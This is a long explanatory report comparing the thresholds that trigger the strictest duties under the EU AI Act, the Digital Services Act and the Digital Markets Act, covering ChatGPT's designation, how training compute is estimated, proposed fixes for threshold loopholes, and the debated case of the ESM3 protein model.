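# Capability thresholds and gatekeeper designation as triggers for EU digital regulation

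## Three EU laws and what each one regulates

Three of the European Union's (EU) digital laws reserve their strictest duties for a small number of products or companies. The Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), both from 2022, cover online services such as search engines, social networks and app stores. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers artificial intelligence. Each law's trigger is the legal test that determines who bears the stricter duties.

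ChatGPT, the AI assistant of the American company OpenAI, falls within the subject matter of all three laws. It uses an AI model, the trained software that writes its replies. It is also an online service that can search the web and has an audience OpenAI can count. OpenAI has a turnover, a market value and other products. The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose AI attach to the model, the DSA's strictest duties to the service, and the DMA's to the company.

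OpenAI's status differs under the three laws. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the DSA on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI is not a designated "gatekeeper" under the DMA. The Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), an April report on how the DMA is working, lists seven gatekeepers: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. In September, Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) still treated a gatekeeper designation for OpenAI as a future possibility. Under the AI Act, status can differ between OpenAI's models because it depends mainly on how much computation was used to train each one.

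One of the three EU laws bases stricter duties on what a system can do, another on how many people it reaches, and the third on which firm runs it.

### Regulating before harm occurs

Under competition law, the older tool against powerful companies, authorities mostly investigate what a company has already done and intervene if they find an infringement. The Commission, the EU's executive body, still uses it for AI. In December 2025 it opened an antitrust investigation into a Meta policy that shut other companies' AI assistants out of WhatsApp, and in April 2026 it was still pursuing interim measures to reverse the exclusion.

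The stricter duties in the AI Act, the DSA and the DMA apply *ex ante*, meaning that a company has to comply from a known date even if nobody has shown that it caused harm. In its review of the DMA, the European Commission argued that case-by-case enforcement would have cost more and taken significantly longer to produce the same benefits, if it could have produced them at all. That is plausible, but the Commission proposed the DMA and now enforces it, and nobody can observe how the alternative would have worked.

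Lawmakers who want to regulate before harm occurs need another criterion for deciding what a law covers. It is hard to measure directly how dangerous a model is, how far a service affects elections or children, or how much power a company holds over the businesses that depend on it, so lawmakers use proxies that are easy to measure. They use training compute as a proxy for a model's capability and monthly users as a proxy for a service's effect on society. For a company's hold over a market, the DMA combines measures of money, users and time.

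Exceeding a numerical threshold is never enough on its own, because the product must also be of a type the law covers. ChatGPT passed 120 million EU users in late 2025, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, when the DSA's threshold was 45 million. It was designated months later. The remaining dispute was over whether an AI assistant could count as a search engine.

### Models under the AI Act

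The AI Act aims to promote the uptake of AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's Q&A on the Act. Most of its rules concern AI systems, meaning finished products, and depend on what people use them for. The Act bans some practices, such as using AI to read employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. It sets requirements for high-risk uses such as border control. Chatbot providers must let people know that they are talking to a machine, regardless of how many users the chatbot has.

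A separate chapter covers models. A model is a component that becomes a system once a developer adds other parts, such as a user interface. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many products. Large models that generate text, images or audio are the standard example. Regulating the model addresses risks before they spread to every product that contains it.

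Within this group, the Act sets apart general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A model belongs there if it has "high impact capabilities", according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the text as it stood in July 2026. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOPs). A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers, and the total across all of training is the model's training compute.

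A chip that performed 10^15 operations per second would need about 317 years to perform 10^25. Ten thousand such chips working together would need about twelve days. Only a developer with a great deal of hardware can reach the threshold, which is part of its appeal as a filter. The Commission can also place a model in the class by decision, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

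Providers of these models must manage the risks the models create, including risks from their capacity to act autonomously and from their use in AI agents, which are programs that carry out actions as well as answer questions. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises the providers. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%..." (The Next Web, August 2026).

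### Services under the Digital Services Act

The DSA regulates intermediary services, which carry, store or help people find information that mostly comes from others. Its stated aim, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022), is a "safe, predictable and trusted online environment" that leaves room for innovation and protects fundamental rights.

Two kinds of intermediary, online platforms and online search engines, can face the strictest duties. The adopted text, which the Council of the European Union published, defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public, as a social network does. An online search engine lets people search, in principle, all websites. Either kind becomes "very large" when it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and the Commission designates it. The user threshold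 is roughly one in ten people in the EU (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*).

OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page reports that ChatGPT's search feature had a six-month average of 159.1 million EU users at designation, about three and a half times the threshold. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that these are only some of ChatGPT's EU users, because many conversations don't use web search.

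Once designated, a provider must every year assess the "systemic risks" of its service, a term with a different legal meaning in the AI Act. The assessment covers illegal content, fundamental rights, elections, public security, the protection of minors, and physical and mental well-being. The provider must repeat it before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. It must also reduce the risks it finds, pay for an independent audit at least once a year and give approved researchers access to data. OpenAI has begun to sell advertising in ChatGPT in Europe, so it will also have to publish a repository of the advertisements. These duties start four months after the Commission notifies the provider, which is January 2027 for ChatGPT. The Commission supervises providers together with the national regulator, which in Ireland is Coimisiún na Meán. Fines can reach 6%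 of global annual turnover.

### Firms under the Digital Markets Act

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (DMA, 2022) addresses economic power. Its aim is "contestable and fair markets in the digital sector". A market is contestable when a rival with a better product can enter and challenge the leading company. Fairness means that the leading company does not exploit other businesses' dependence on it to gain a disproportionate advantage over them.

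The DMA designates the undertaking, which means the whole corporate group, however many subsidiaries it has. The designation decision then lists the particular services to which the duties apply. Each must be a core platform service, one of ten kinds named in the law:

- online intermediation services, such as marketplaces and app stores
- search engines
- web browsers
- operating systems for phones, computers and other devices
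- social networks
- services for sharing videos
- messaging apps
- cloud computing
- virtual assistants
- advertising services, when the company also provides one of the other nine

The Digital Markets Act's list of core platform services has no separate category for generative AI, so a chatbot could be included only if it fits an existing category. In its April review, the Commission committed to examining whether some AI services count as virtual assistants, which are on the list.

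Such a service matters under the DMA because it stands between business users and end users. Business users are people or companies that use the service in the course of providing goods or services to others, and end users are everyone else who uses it. On Booking.com, a service on the Commission's list, the hotel is a business user and the traveller looking for a room is an end user. If most travellers book through one site, it becomes a gateway whose terms hotels can hardly refuse.

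To meet the numerical test for gatekeepers, a company must provide the same core platform service in at least three member states. It must also be large enough financially, which means either that its EU turnover reached €7.5 billion three financial years running or that its market value averaged €75 billion or more in the latest year. The service must have had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three financial years. A service can therefore reach the DSA's threshold of 45 million users years before its owner meets the gatekeeper test.

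A gatekeeper has six months to comply with a long list of conduct rules. It may not combine a person's data across its services without consent, or rank its own products above similar ones from other companies. It must let people remove most pre-installed apps, change default settings, and take their data elsewhere. A gatekeeper in search must share search data with competing search engines on fair terms. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of worldwide turnover, or up to 20% if it repeats the same or a similar infringement within eight years.

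### The three triggers side by side

| | AI Act | Digital Services Act | Digital Markets Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | Uptake of AI, with protection of health, safety and fundamental rights | A safe, predictable and trusted online environment | Contestable and fair digital markets |
| **Object** | A general-purpose AI model | An online platform or search engine | A company that provides core platform services |
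| **Number** | More than 10^25 FLOP of training compute | At least 45 million average monthly users in the EU | €7.5 billion EU turnover or €75 billion market value; 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU; user figures met for three years |
| **Who decides** | The presumption applies above the number; the Commission can add other models | The Commission | The Commission, normally within 45 working days of complete information |
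| **Main stricter duties** | Managing the model's systemic risks | Yearly risk assessment, risk reduction, independent audit, data access for researchers | Limits on combining data and on self-preference; open access, free choice of defaults, data portability |
| **Maximum fine** | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 6% of global turnover | 10% of global turnover; 20% for repeat infringements |

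The numerical thresholds have different legal effects. Under the DSA, a platform or search engine qualifies for designation if it has at least 45 million users. A provider may dispute the count or deny that its service is a platform or search engine, but it cannot avoid designation by arguing that its users face little risk. The Commission cannot designate a service with fewer users.

Under the AI Act and the DMA, meeting the numerical threshold only creates a presumption, a legal assumption that the real test is met. The company may try to rebut it. Under the DMA, a company can succeed only "exceptionally", and the Commission may reject its arguments without a fuller investigation if they do not "manifestly call into question" the presumption. Both laws also let the Commission make a designation below the threshold after examining the facts, which is known as qualitative designation.

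The laws also differ in how they treat those below the trigger. A search engine with 44 million EU users must still meet the DSA's general obligations, and Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the Commission and OpenAI had treated ChatGPT as subject to them since 2024. The AI Act likewise has basic rules for all general-purpose models. The DMA has no lower tier, so a company that narrowly avoids gatekeeper status has none of the gatekeeper's duties.

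A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million under the AI Act, €1.2 billion under the DSA and €2 billion under the DMA (€4 billion for a repeat infringement). The AI Act's €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Company size affects the penalty under all three laws, but it plays no part in the numerical triggers of the AI Act and the DSA. By Hajdari's count, DSA fines totalled about €870 million by the end of August 2026, including a single €550 million fine against the shopping site AliExpress.

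## Deciding whether a model crosses the compute threshold

Under the AI Act, the provider makes the first calculation. The provider is the company or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. It has to establish whether the model is general-purpose and whether it has high-impact capabilities. There is no settled test for high-impact capabilities, so the answer usually depends on how much compute was used to train the model.

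The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets each step. The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, but they do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

### Is the model general-purpose?

The Act defines a general-purpose model by the breadth of what it can do and gives no number, but the Commission has supplied one. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold, and it can generate language (as text or speech), or images or video from text. Language matters most because, in the Commission's view, no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities.

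The figure derives from a recital, an explanatory paragraph at the front of an EU law, which mentions models with at least a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The Commission estimated that training eight models with between 0.6 billion and 3.8 billion parameters took from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. An earlier draft proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The Commission raised the number after deciding that several of its smaller examples were academic or non-profit research projects, which the Act was not really aimed at.

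The 10^23 FLOP threshold is only an indication, and the definition prevails where the two conflict. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech exceeds the threshold and produces text, but it does not meet the definition because it does one narrow job. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP still meets the definition if, exceptionally, it performs a wide range of tasks well.

### Does it have high-impact capabilities?

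The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", so the Commission expects the bar to rise as models improve. This standard is hard to apply in advance because, as *Recital 111* says, people may understand a model's full capabilities better once it is on the market. The recital calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations" of capabilities, and the Act therefore presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities.

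The Act's compute threshold is fixed, but its definition of high-impact capabilities changes as the most advanced models improve. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have these capabilities even if the leading models used many times more compute and easily outperform it. Its provider can only try to rebut the presumption.

The rules are less clear for a model below 10^25 FLOP that matches the best models available. The wording of Article 51 also covers such a model, and Article 52 would oblige its provider to report it. In practice, though, only two facts currently trigger the duty to notify under the guidelines: exceeding 10^25 FLOP, and making a very large modification to a model already in the class.

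### Which computation counts

The threshold applies to cumulative compute, which covers pre-training (the long first run on a huge body of data), fine-tuning (later training on selected data) and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by a model). The Commission generally wants providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but it lists exceptions.

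| Counts towards 10^25 FLOP | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the model's parameters | Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
| The earlier training of any existing parameters that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Training a "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from, a technique called distillation |
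| | Training auxiliary models, such as reward models that score the main model's answers |
| | Research runs and failed data experiments that teach the staff something but add nothing to the model |

If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100.

The Commission also treats everything the provider does after the start of the large pre-training run as work on the same model, so a new version name does not reset the count. Suppose a provider trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later improves it with another 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the provider has to notify the Commission.

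### Two ways to estimate compute

A provider can work from its hardware. It multiplies the number of chips (N) by the seconds they ran (L), their peak speed in operations per second (H) and the share of that peak they achieved (U):

C = N × L × H × U

One of the Commission's examples is an image model trained for 200,000 chip-hours. With each chip peaking at 3 × 10^14 operations per second and running at 50% utilisation, training took 200,000 × 3,600 × 3 × 10^14 × 0.5, or about 10^23 FLOP. For a newer chip, Nvidia's H100, the Commission assumes a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. At 50% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP would take about 5.6 million H100 chip-hours, or 23 days on 10,000 chips.

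The other method works from the model's size. For many large language models, compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (P) times the number of training tokens (D), where a token is a word or part of a word:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The six is made up of about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters afterwards. For a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

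6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the threshold.

This shortcut suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Other designs use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. For example, a model might have a trillion parameters, use 50 billion of them for each token, and train on 20 trillion tokens. The formula gives 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP if all the parameters are counted and 6 × 10^24 if only the 50 billion are, and these results fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The smaller figure is closer to the guidelines' underlying method, which multiplies the number of training passes by the operations performed in each.

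All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision. The estimate has to be accurate to within 30% in the provider's best judgement. For the 405-billion-parameter model, that gives a range of 2.7 to 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is entirely above the threshold. But a provider that honestly estimates 8.5 × 10^24 could have a true figure of 1.1 × 10^25, which would also be above it.

### When another company modifies the model

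Companies often further train models made by others. The Commission did not want every such company to take on a provider's duties, so its guidelines set another indicative threshold. A company becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

For the model above, the threshold is a third of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 1.3 × 10^25. A company that fine-tunes the model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, about 5% of the original compute, is well below that threshold, but one that uses 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP becomes a provider. Because the original was already a model with systemic risk, the Act presumes that the new one is too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the stricter duties. It has to document only its own changes.

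If the modifying company cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the guidelines instead use a third of the relevant threshold as the cutoff. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is not. The modifying company's legal status can therefore depend on what the original developer chose to disclose. A company that adds 5 × 10^24 FLOP to our example model is a provider if it cannot find out or estimate the original figure, but not if it knows the figure, because it has added only 13%.

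The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications would meet the one-third test. It expected the number to grow as companies use more compute to modify models.

### Notice, arguments and decision

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the requirement or "it becomes known that it will be met". Providers usually know before the model meets the requirement, because they reserve chips and budget long before a large run. The guidelines therefore expect them to estimate total compute before pre-training begins. If the plan for our 405-billion-parameter model shows 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the two weeks start then, before the model exists. A provider whose plan stays below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute use for the whole life of the model.

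In the notice, the provider gives its compute estimate to two significant figures and describes how it reached it. The provider may also argue that its model, "exceptionally", presents no systemic risk. The most natural argument is that the model does not match the most advanced ones, supported by benchmark results or, if training is unfinished, forecast results. The burden of proof is on the provider, and its arguments must manifestly call the presumption of systemic risk into question. The Commission will also consider how far the compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so the presumption should be easier to rebut for a model at 1.2 × 10^25 than for one at 3.8 × 10^25.

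A provider may also accept that its model is among the most advanced but argue that it still poses no systemic risk. The Commission holds that safeguards do not support this argument, because a model with good safeguards still has the risks they are meant to reduce. In its view, the provider can rely on safeguards later, when it shows how it manages those risks.

If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it first sends the provider a draft decision and hears its response. Filing arguments does not suspend the stricter duties, which apply from the moment the model meets the condition. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, so even a provider with a good case may have to comply with the duties for some time. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

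A provider that does not notify the Commission risks a fine, and the Commission can designate the model anyway. The duties then date back to when the model first met the condition.

These rules have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not demand information, evaluate models or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

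### How many models are over the line

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimated that around 20 models from fewer than 20 developers were above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024. They used the database of Epoch AI, a research group whose own undated count lists 33 publicly disclosed models above the threshold. When a developer reveals nothing about training, Epoch AI infers the compute from benchmark performance. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will be above the threshold by the end of 2028.

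None of these counts matches the legal definition of a model with systemic risk. They include models that nobody offers in the EU, may list two versions separately when the Commission would treat them as one model, and miss whatever developers do not disclose. The true number in late 2026 is probably well above 33, but that is a guess from the trend.

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. As of early December 2026, no such list appears to be public. There also appear to be no public figures for how many providers have notified the Commission, contested their classification or contested it successfully.

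The AI Office evidently has its own working list. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions. A Chinese legal commentary, 虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), reports more than 30 recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and notes that the Commission did not publish the full list. According to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), in September the Commission would not say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU.

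### Self-reported figures and disputed totals

The provider supplies every number used in the procedure, including the chip-hours and token counts. The AI Office can redo the arithmetic in a notice, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that neither the EU nor the United States had built an independent technical means of checking reported training compute or whether developers had disclosed all the relevant runs. If a developer publishes its model's parameters, outsiders can count them, but they still have to take the developer's word for the number of training tokens.

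The AI Office can now demand documents and test models itself. It has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That staff looks large enough to audit a few doubtful cases near the threshold, but small for the number of models forecast for 2028.

Honest providers can also disagree with the Commission about which compute counts. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. The guidelines' annex on compute does not mention this technique by name. The attempts look like non-public synthetic data, so the compute used to generate them should count, including for failed attempts. The compute used to train the reward model that scores them does not count. The annex leaves open whether the compute used to run the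 reward model counts, which could determine whether a model close to 10^25 FLOP crosses the threshold.

Splitting the work between companies creates a harder problem when the companies are independent. The Commission counts training that a contractor does on the provider's behalf. Suppose instead that one developer releases a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and an independent company trains it further with 2.4 × 10^24. The guidelines count inherited parameters, so the resulting model's total compute is 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. But the second company added only 30% of the original compute, less than the one-third that would make it a provider under the indicative test. The first developer's own model is still below the threshold, so neither company has to notify the Commission. The Commission could reply that the one-third figure is only an indication and that the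 modification changed the model significantly, but it would first have to find out about the model.

### Loopholes and proposed remedies

In January 2025, Pistillo and Villalobos examined four techniques that let a developer build a more capable model with less compute counted toward the threshold. In the guidelines, issued six months later, the Commission closed some of the gaps they identified and deliberately left another open.

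The first technique is to heavily fine-tune a model that starts below the threshold. They thought the EU's cumulative count probably covered this already, and the guidelines confirm that it does when the same provider does the fine-tuning. They were mostly worried about American rules, for which they proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute. They based this figure on published scaling data, in which about 14.4% more compute produced the smallest improvement they could reliably detect. By that measure, a company can detectably improve a model with less than half the compute that would make it a provider under the Commission's one-third rule. This is awkward for the rule, although its purpose is different, since it determines who is responsible for the modified model.

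Distillation is the larger gap. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing an existing model in this and similar ways can cut the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. A developer might train a large model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, keep it in-house and use it to train a smaller one with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training the smaller model takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. To this, the guidelines add the compute used to generate any private training text with the large model, but they expressly exclude the 5 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the large model itself.

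Pistillo and Villalobos suggest either applying the stricter duties to any distilled model whose teacher exceeded the threshold, or lowering the threshold for such models in proportion to the compute saved by distillation, to about 10^24 FLOP in the EU. The first option is simpler because the regulator needs to know only whether the teacher exceeded the threshold, but it would also catch small, weak models that learned from a strong one. The second requires a reliable estimate of the compute saved, and Pistillo and Villalobos admit that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure it.

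A developer can also expand a trained model by adding new parameters and continuing to train it, which reduced the compute needed by between 20% and 76% in experiments cited by Pistillo and Villalobos. The guidelines count the compute used to train the original parameters, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by counting only the training done after the expansion. However, the guidelines do not adjust for the efficiency gain. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the EU threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^24 FLOP or, more cautiously, to 2 × 10^24.

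The last technique moves computation from training to use. A model that works longer on each request, for example by trying many answers and choosing the best, can match one that had far more training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that spending 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on a request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. The EU's count leaves out the compute that a model uses to answer its users. Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting the excess into an equivalent amount of training compute and adding it to the total, so that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could count as one trained with 10^26. They expected cost to discourage developers from exploiting this technique, because developers pay for the extra computation on every request. Their proposal would be difficult to administer, because the same model can use little compute for one customer and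 a lot for another, and the provider has to send its notice before either has used it.

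## Designating a model below the threshold, and changing the threshold

A developer can build a very capable model with less than 10^25 FLOP, for example by distilling it from a larger one. Under Article 51(1)(b) of the AI Act, reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, the Commission can still place such a general-purpose model in the stricter class if it decides that the model is as capable as the most advanced ones or has a comparable impact.

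The Commission does not appear to have used this power. As of early December 2026, it had published no such decision, though it could have designated a model without announcing it.

### How a designation works

The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. An alert is a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission does not have to act on it. The Commission set up the panel with 60 experts on 16 June 2026, according to the company blog Tech Jacks Solutions (2026).

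According to its FAQ, the European Commission does not expect providers of models below 10^25 FLOP to notify it, so someone other than the provider has to identify such a model before the Commission can designate it.

A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation. Article 52, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. A model's age alone could be such a reason, because the most advanced models keep improving. The provider must also wait at least six months after each decision. If the Commission designated a model on 1 March 2027, the provider could file a request from 1 September. If the Commission upheld the designation on 1 December, the provider would have to wait until 1 June 2028 to file again.

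### The seven criteria

Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider. The wording below follows the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*.

| Criterion | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | A rough measure of the model's size |
| (b) Quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens | Credit for good training data, which a FLOP count ignores |
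| (c) Training compute, or the estimated cost, time or energy of training | A way to estimate scale when the provider has disclosed no FLOP figure |
| (d) Types of input and output, and the state of the art for each | Comparison with similar models; the annex names biological sequences as an example |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy, scalability, access to tools and the ability to learn new tasks | The most direct evidence of capability |
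| (f) High impact on the EU's internal market due to reach | A presumption of high impact at 10,000 registered business users established in the EU |
| (g) Number of registered end users | A second measure of reach, with no figure attached |

The first three criteria overlap heavily, since parameters multiplied by tokens largely determine compute. A model well below 10^25 FLOP will usually score low on all three, so the Commission will have to justify designating it mostly on the other four. In its FAQ, the Commission suggests that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive", which matters for models that power AI agents.

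The annex does not weight its criteria or specify how many a model must meet. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment". This lets the Commission deal with unusual models, but makes the result hard for providers to predict.

### A reach test inside the AI Act

Criteria (f) and (g) don't fit the summary in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which describes the law as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities". If a company trains a mediocre model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP and offers it to 12,000 registered business customers in the EU, the Commission may presume that the model has a high impact on the internal market, regardless of its capabilities.

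EU law applies this kind of test to platforms, and the DMA uses the same figure of 10,000 business users. The AI Act's version is looser in one respect, because it counts businesses to which the provider has made the model available, so a customer that registered once and never came back seems to count. But the presumption covers only market impact, and the Commission still has to decide whether to designate the model.

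Lawyers could dispute whether reach is ever enough by itself to justify designation. Recital 111 supports designation based on reach, because it treats high-impact capabilities and significant market impact as alternatives. The Act's definition of systemic risk is narrower and refers to a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The provider of a popular but weak model would rely on that definition, since a recital cannot override an article. The Commission would reply that Article 51(1)(b) itself covers "capabilities or an impact". Reach looks safer as a supporting argument for designating a model already close to the frontier.

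In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) argue that wide use creates risks of its own. They wrote the study as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service. A chatbot with a slight political bias has little effect on one person, but it could shift public debate if millions of people rely on it. Even a model far from the frontier can have such a bias. They consider these harms less severe than the catastrophes a highly capable model might enable, but "almost certainly materialising right now". They give no measurement of the effect.

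They propose counting the people who send more than a set number of requests to a given model each month. Companies that offer models to many users would report a figure for each model, smaller companies would be exempt, and the regulator would add up the figures. For example, a model might have 2 million monthly users in its developer's chatbot and 3,000 customers who connect to it through software, one of whom runs an app with 1.5 million users. The developer would count 2,003,000 users from its own records. Adding the app's report would bring the total to about 3.5 million, with a little double counting.

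Röttger and colleagues suggest that reach should matter only when a model has millions of users. They would count unregistered users by their IP addresses, whereas the annex mentions only registered users. On a literal reading of the annex, a model that people download and run themselves could count as having almost no users. Download figures would not solve this problem, because they do not show how many people use the model or whether they are in the EU.

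Designating a model for its reach might also impose duties poorly suited to the risk. Röttger and colleagues examined the third draft of the code of practice, which providers can voluntarily use to show compliance. The draft singled out only risks from frontier capabilities and treated bias and harm to democratic processes as secondary. Most of the duties were general enough to cover bias too, but the regulator would need a second kind of expertise to check them.

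### The case of ESM3

ESM3 is a family of AI models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's amino-acid sequence, three-dimensional structure or biological function, and the model fills in the rest. Its developer, EvolutionaryScale, has made versions with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest, but the larger two are available only through the company's service, which has safety filters.

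*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, May 2026) argues that the stricter duties should apply to ESM3 and that Article 51(1)(b) is the quickest way to apply them. It also concludes that the Act does not currently regulate the model in a meaningful way.

They start from the risk of biological weapons. They divide an attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. Small improvements at several steps compound because the chances multiply. If an attacker had a 50% chance of success at each of seven independent steps, the chance of completing all seven would be about 0.8%. Raising the chance of success to 60% at four of the steps would double the overall chance to about 1.6%.

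Those percentages are only illustrative, and Qureshi and colleagues have no measured figures to replace them. They based their ratings on ESM3's documentation and their own judgement, and they acknowledge that other researchers think current biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk. The paper gives the Commission a reason to test ESM3 but does not establish how dangerous the model is.

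Designating ESM3 would also require showing that it is general-purpose, because Article 51(1)(b) applies only to general-purpose models. Developers can build ESM3 into other products, which meets one part of the definition. It is harder to show that the model has "significant generality" and performs a wide range of distinct tasks. It can generate sequences, predict structures, annotate functions and design proteins step by step, but all of these tasks concern proteins. The Act does not specify whether breadth within one field is enough.

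Recital 98 supports classifying ESM3 as a general-purpose model, since it says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, should count as general. The Commission's guidelines weigh against this classification, because ESM3 produces none of the kinds of output in their indicative test, and their examples of models outside the definition include one trained specifically to model physical systems. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* would probably exclude ESM3 too, because it scores models in broad cognitive domains such as comprehension and logical reasoning.

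Qureshi and colleagues also appear to have attached the compute figure to the wrong version. They write that EvolutionaryScale trained the smallest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, on 771 billion tokens using 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. The usual formula gives a very different result:

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

That is about 165 times less. For the 98-billion-parameter version, the same formula gives 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which would rise to 1.07 × 10^24 if the model was trained on the data two or three times. The published figure is almost certainly for the largest version.

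Qureshi and colleagues focus on the smallest version of the model because a malicious user could download it and run it without filters. But that version probably falls below even the 10^23 FLOP in the Commission's indicative test. The version that clearly exceeds 10^23 already has access controls, so the case for designation is considerably weaker.

If the Commission accepted that ESM3 is general-purpose, the rest of the argument would be stronger. Annex XIII names biological sequences, which suggests that lawmakers had biological risks in mind. Criterion (d) also refers to the state of the art "for each modality", so the Commission could compare ESM3 with other protein models and ignore its inability to hold a conversation. A sceptic could answer that the annex only helps rank models that are already general-purpose, such as a chatbot that can also read genetic sequences.

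Designation also faces practical obstacles. The Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, although EvolutionaryScale's commercial licences make that exemption hard to claim for the whole family. If ESM3, which dates from 2024, was on the EU market before August 2025, its provider has until August 2027 to comply. Designation cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

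Under the current guidelines, ESM3 is probably not a general-purpose model, so the Commission cannot designate it without departing from its own interpretation. Qureshi and colleagues would prefer the Commission to revise the guidelines as well, for instance by adding a test for generality within a specialised field. They also discuss amending the Act so that the Commission could designate a model whether or not it is general-purpose. An amendment would take longer, but it would address the underlying problem that a narrow model can be dangerous.

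### How well training compute still tracks capability

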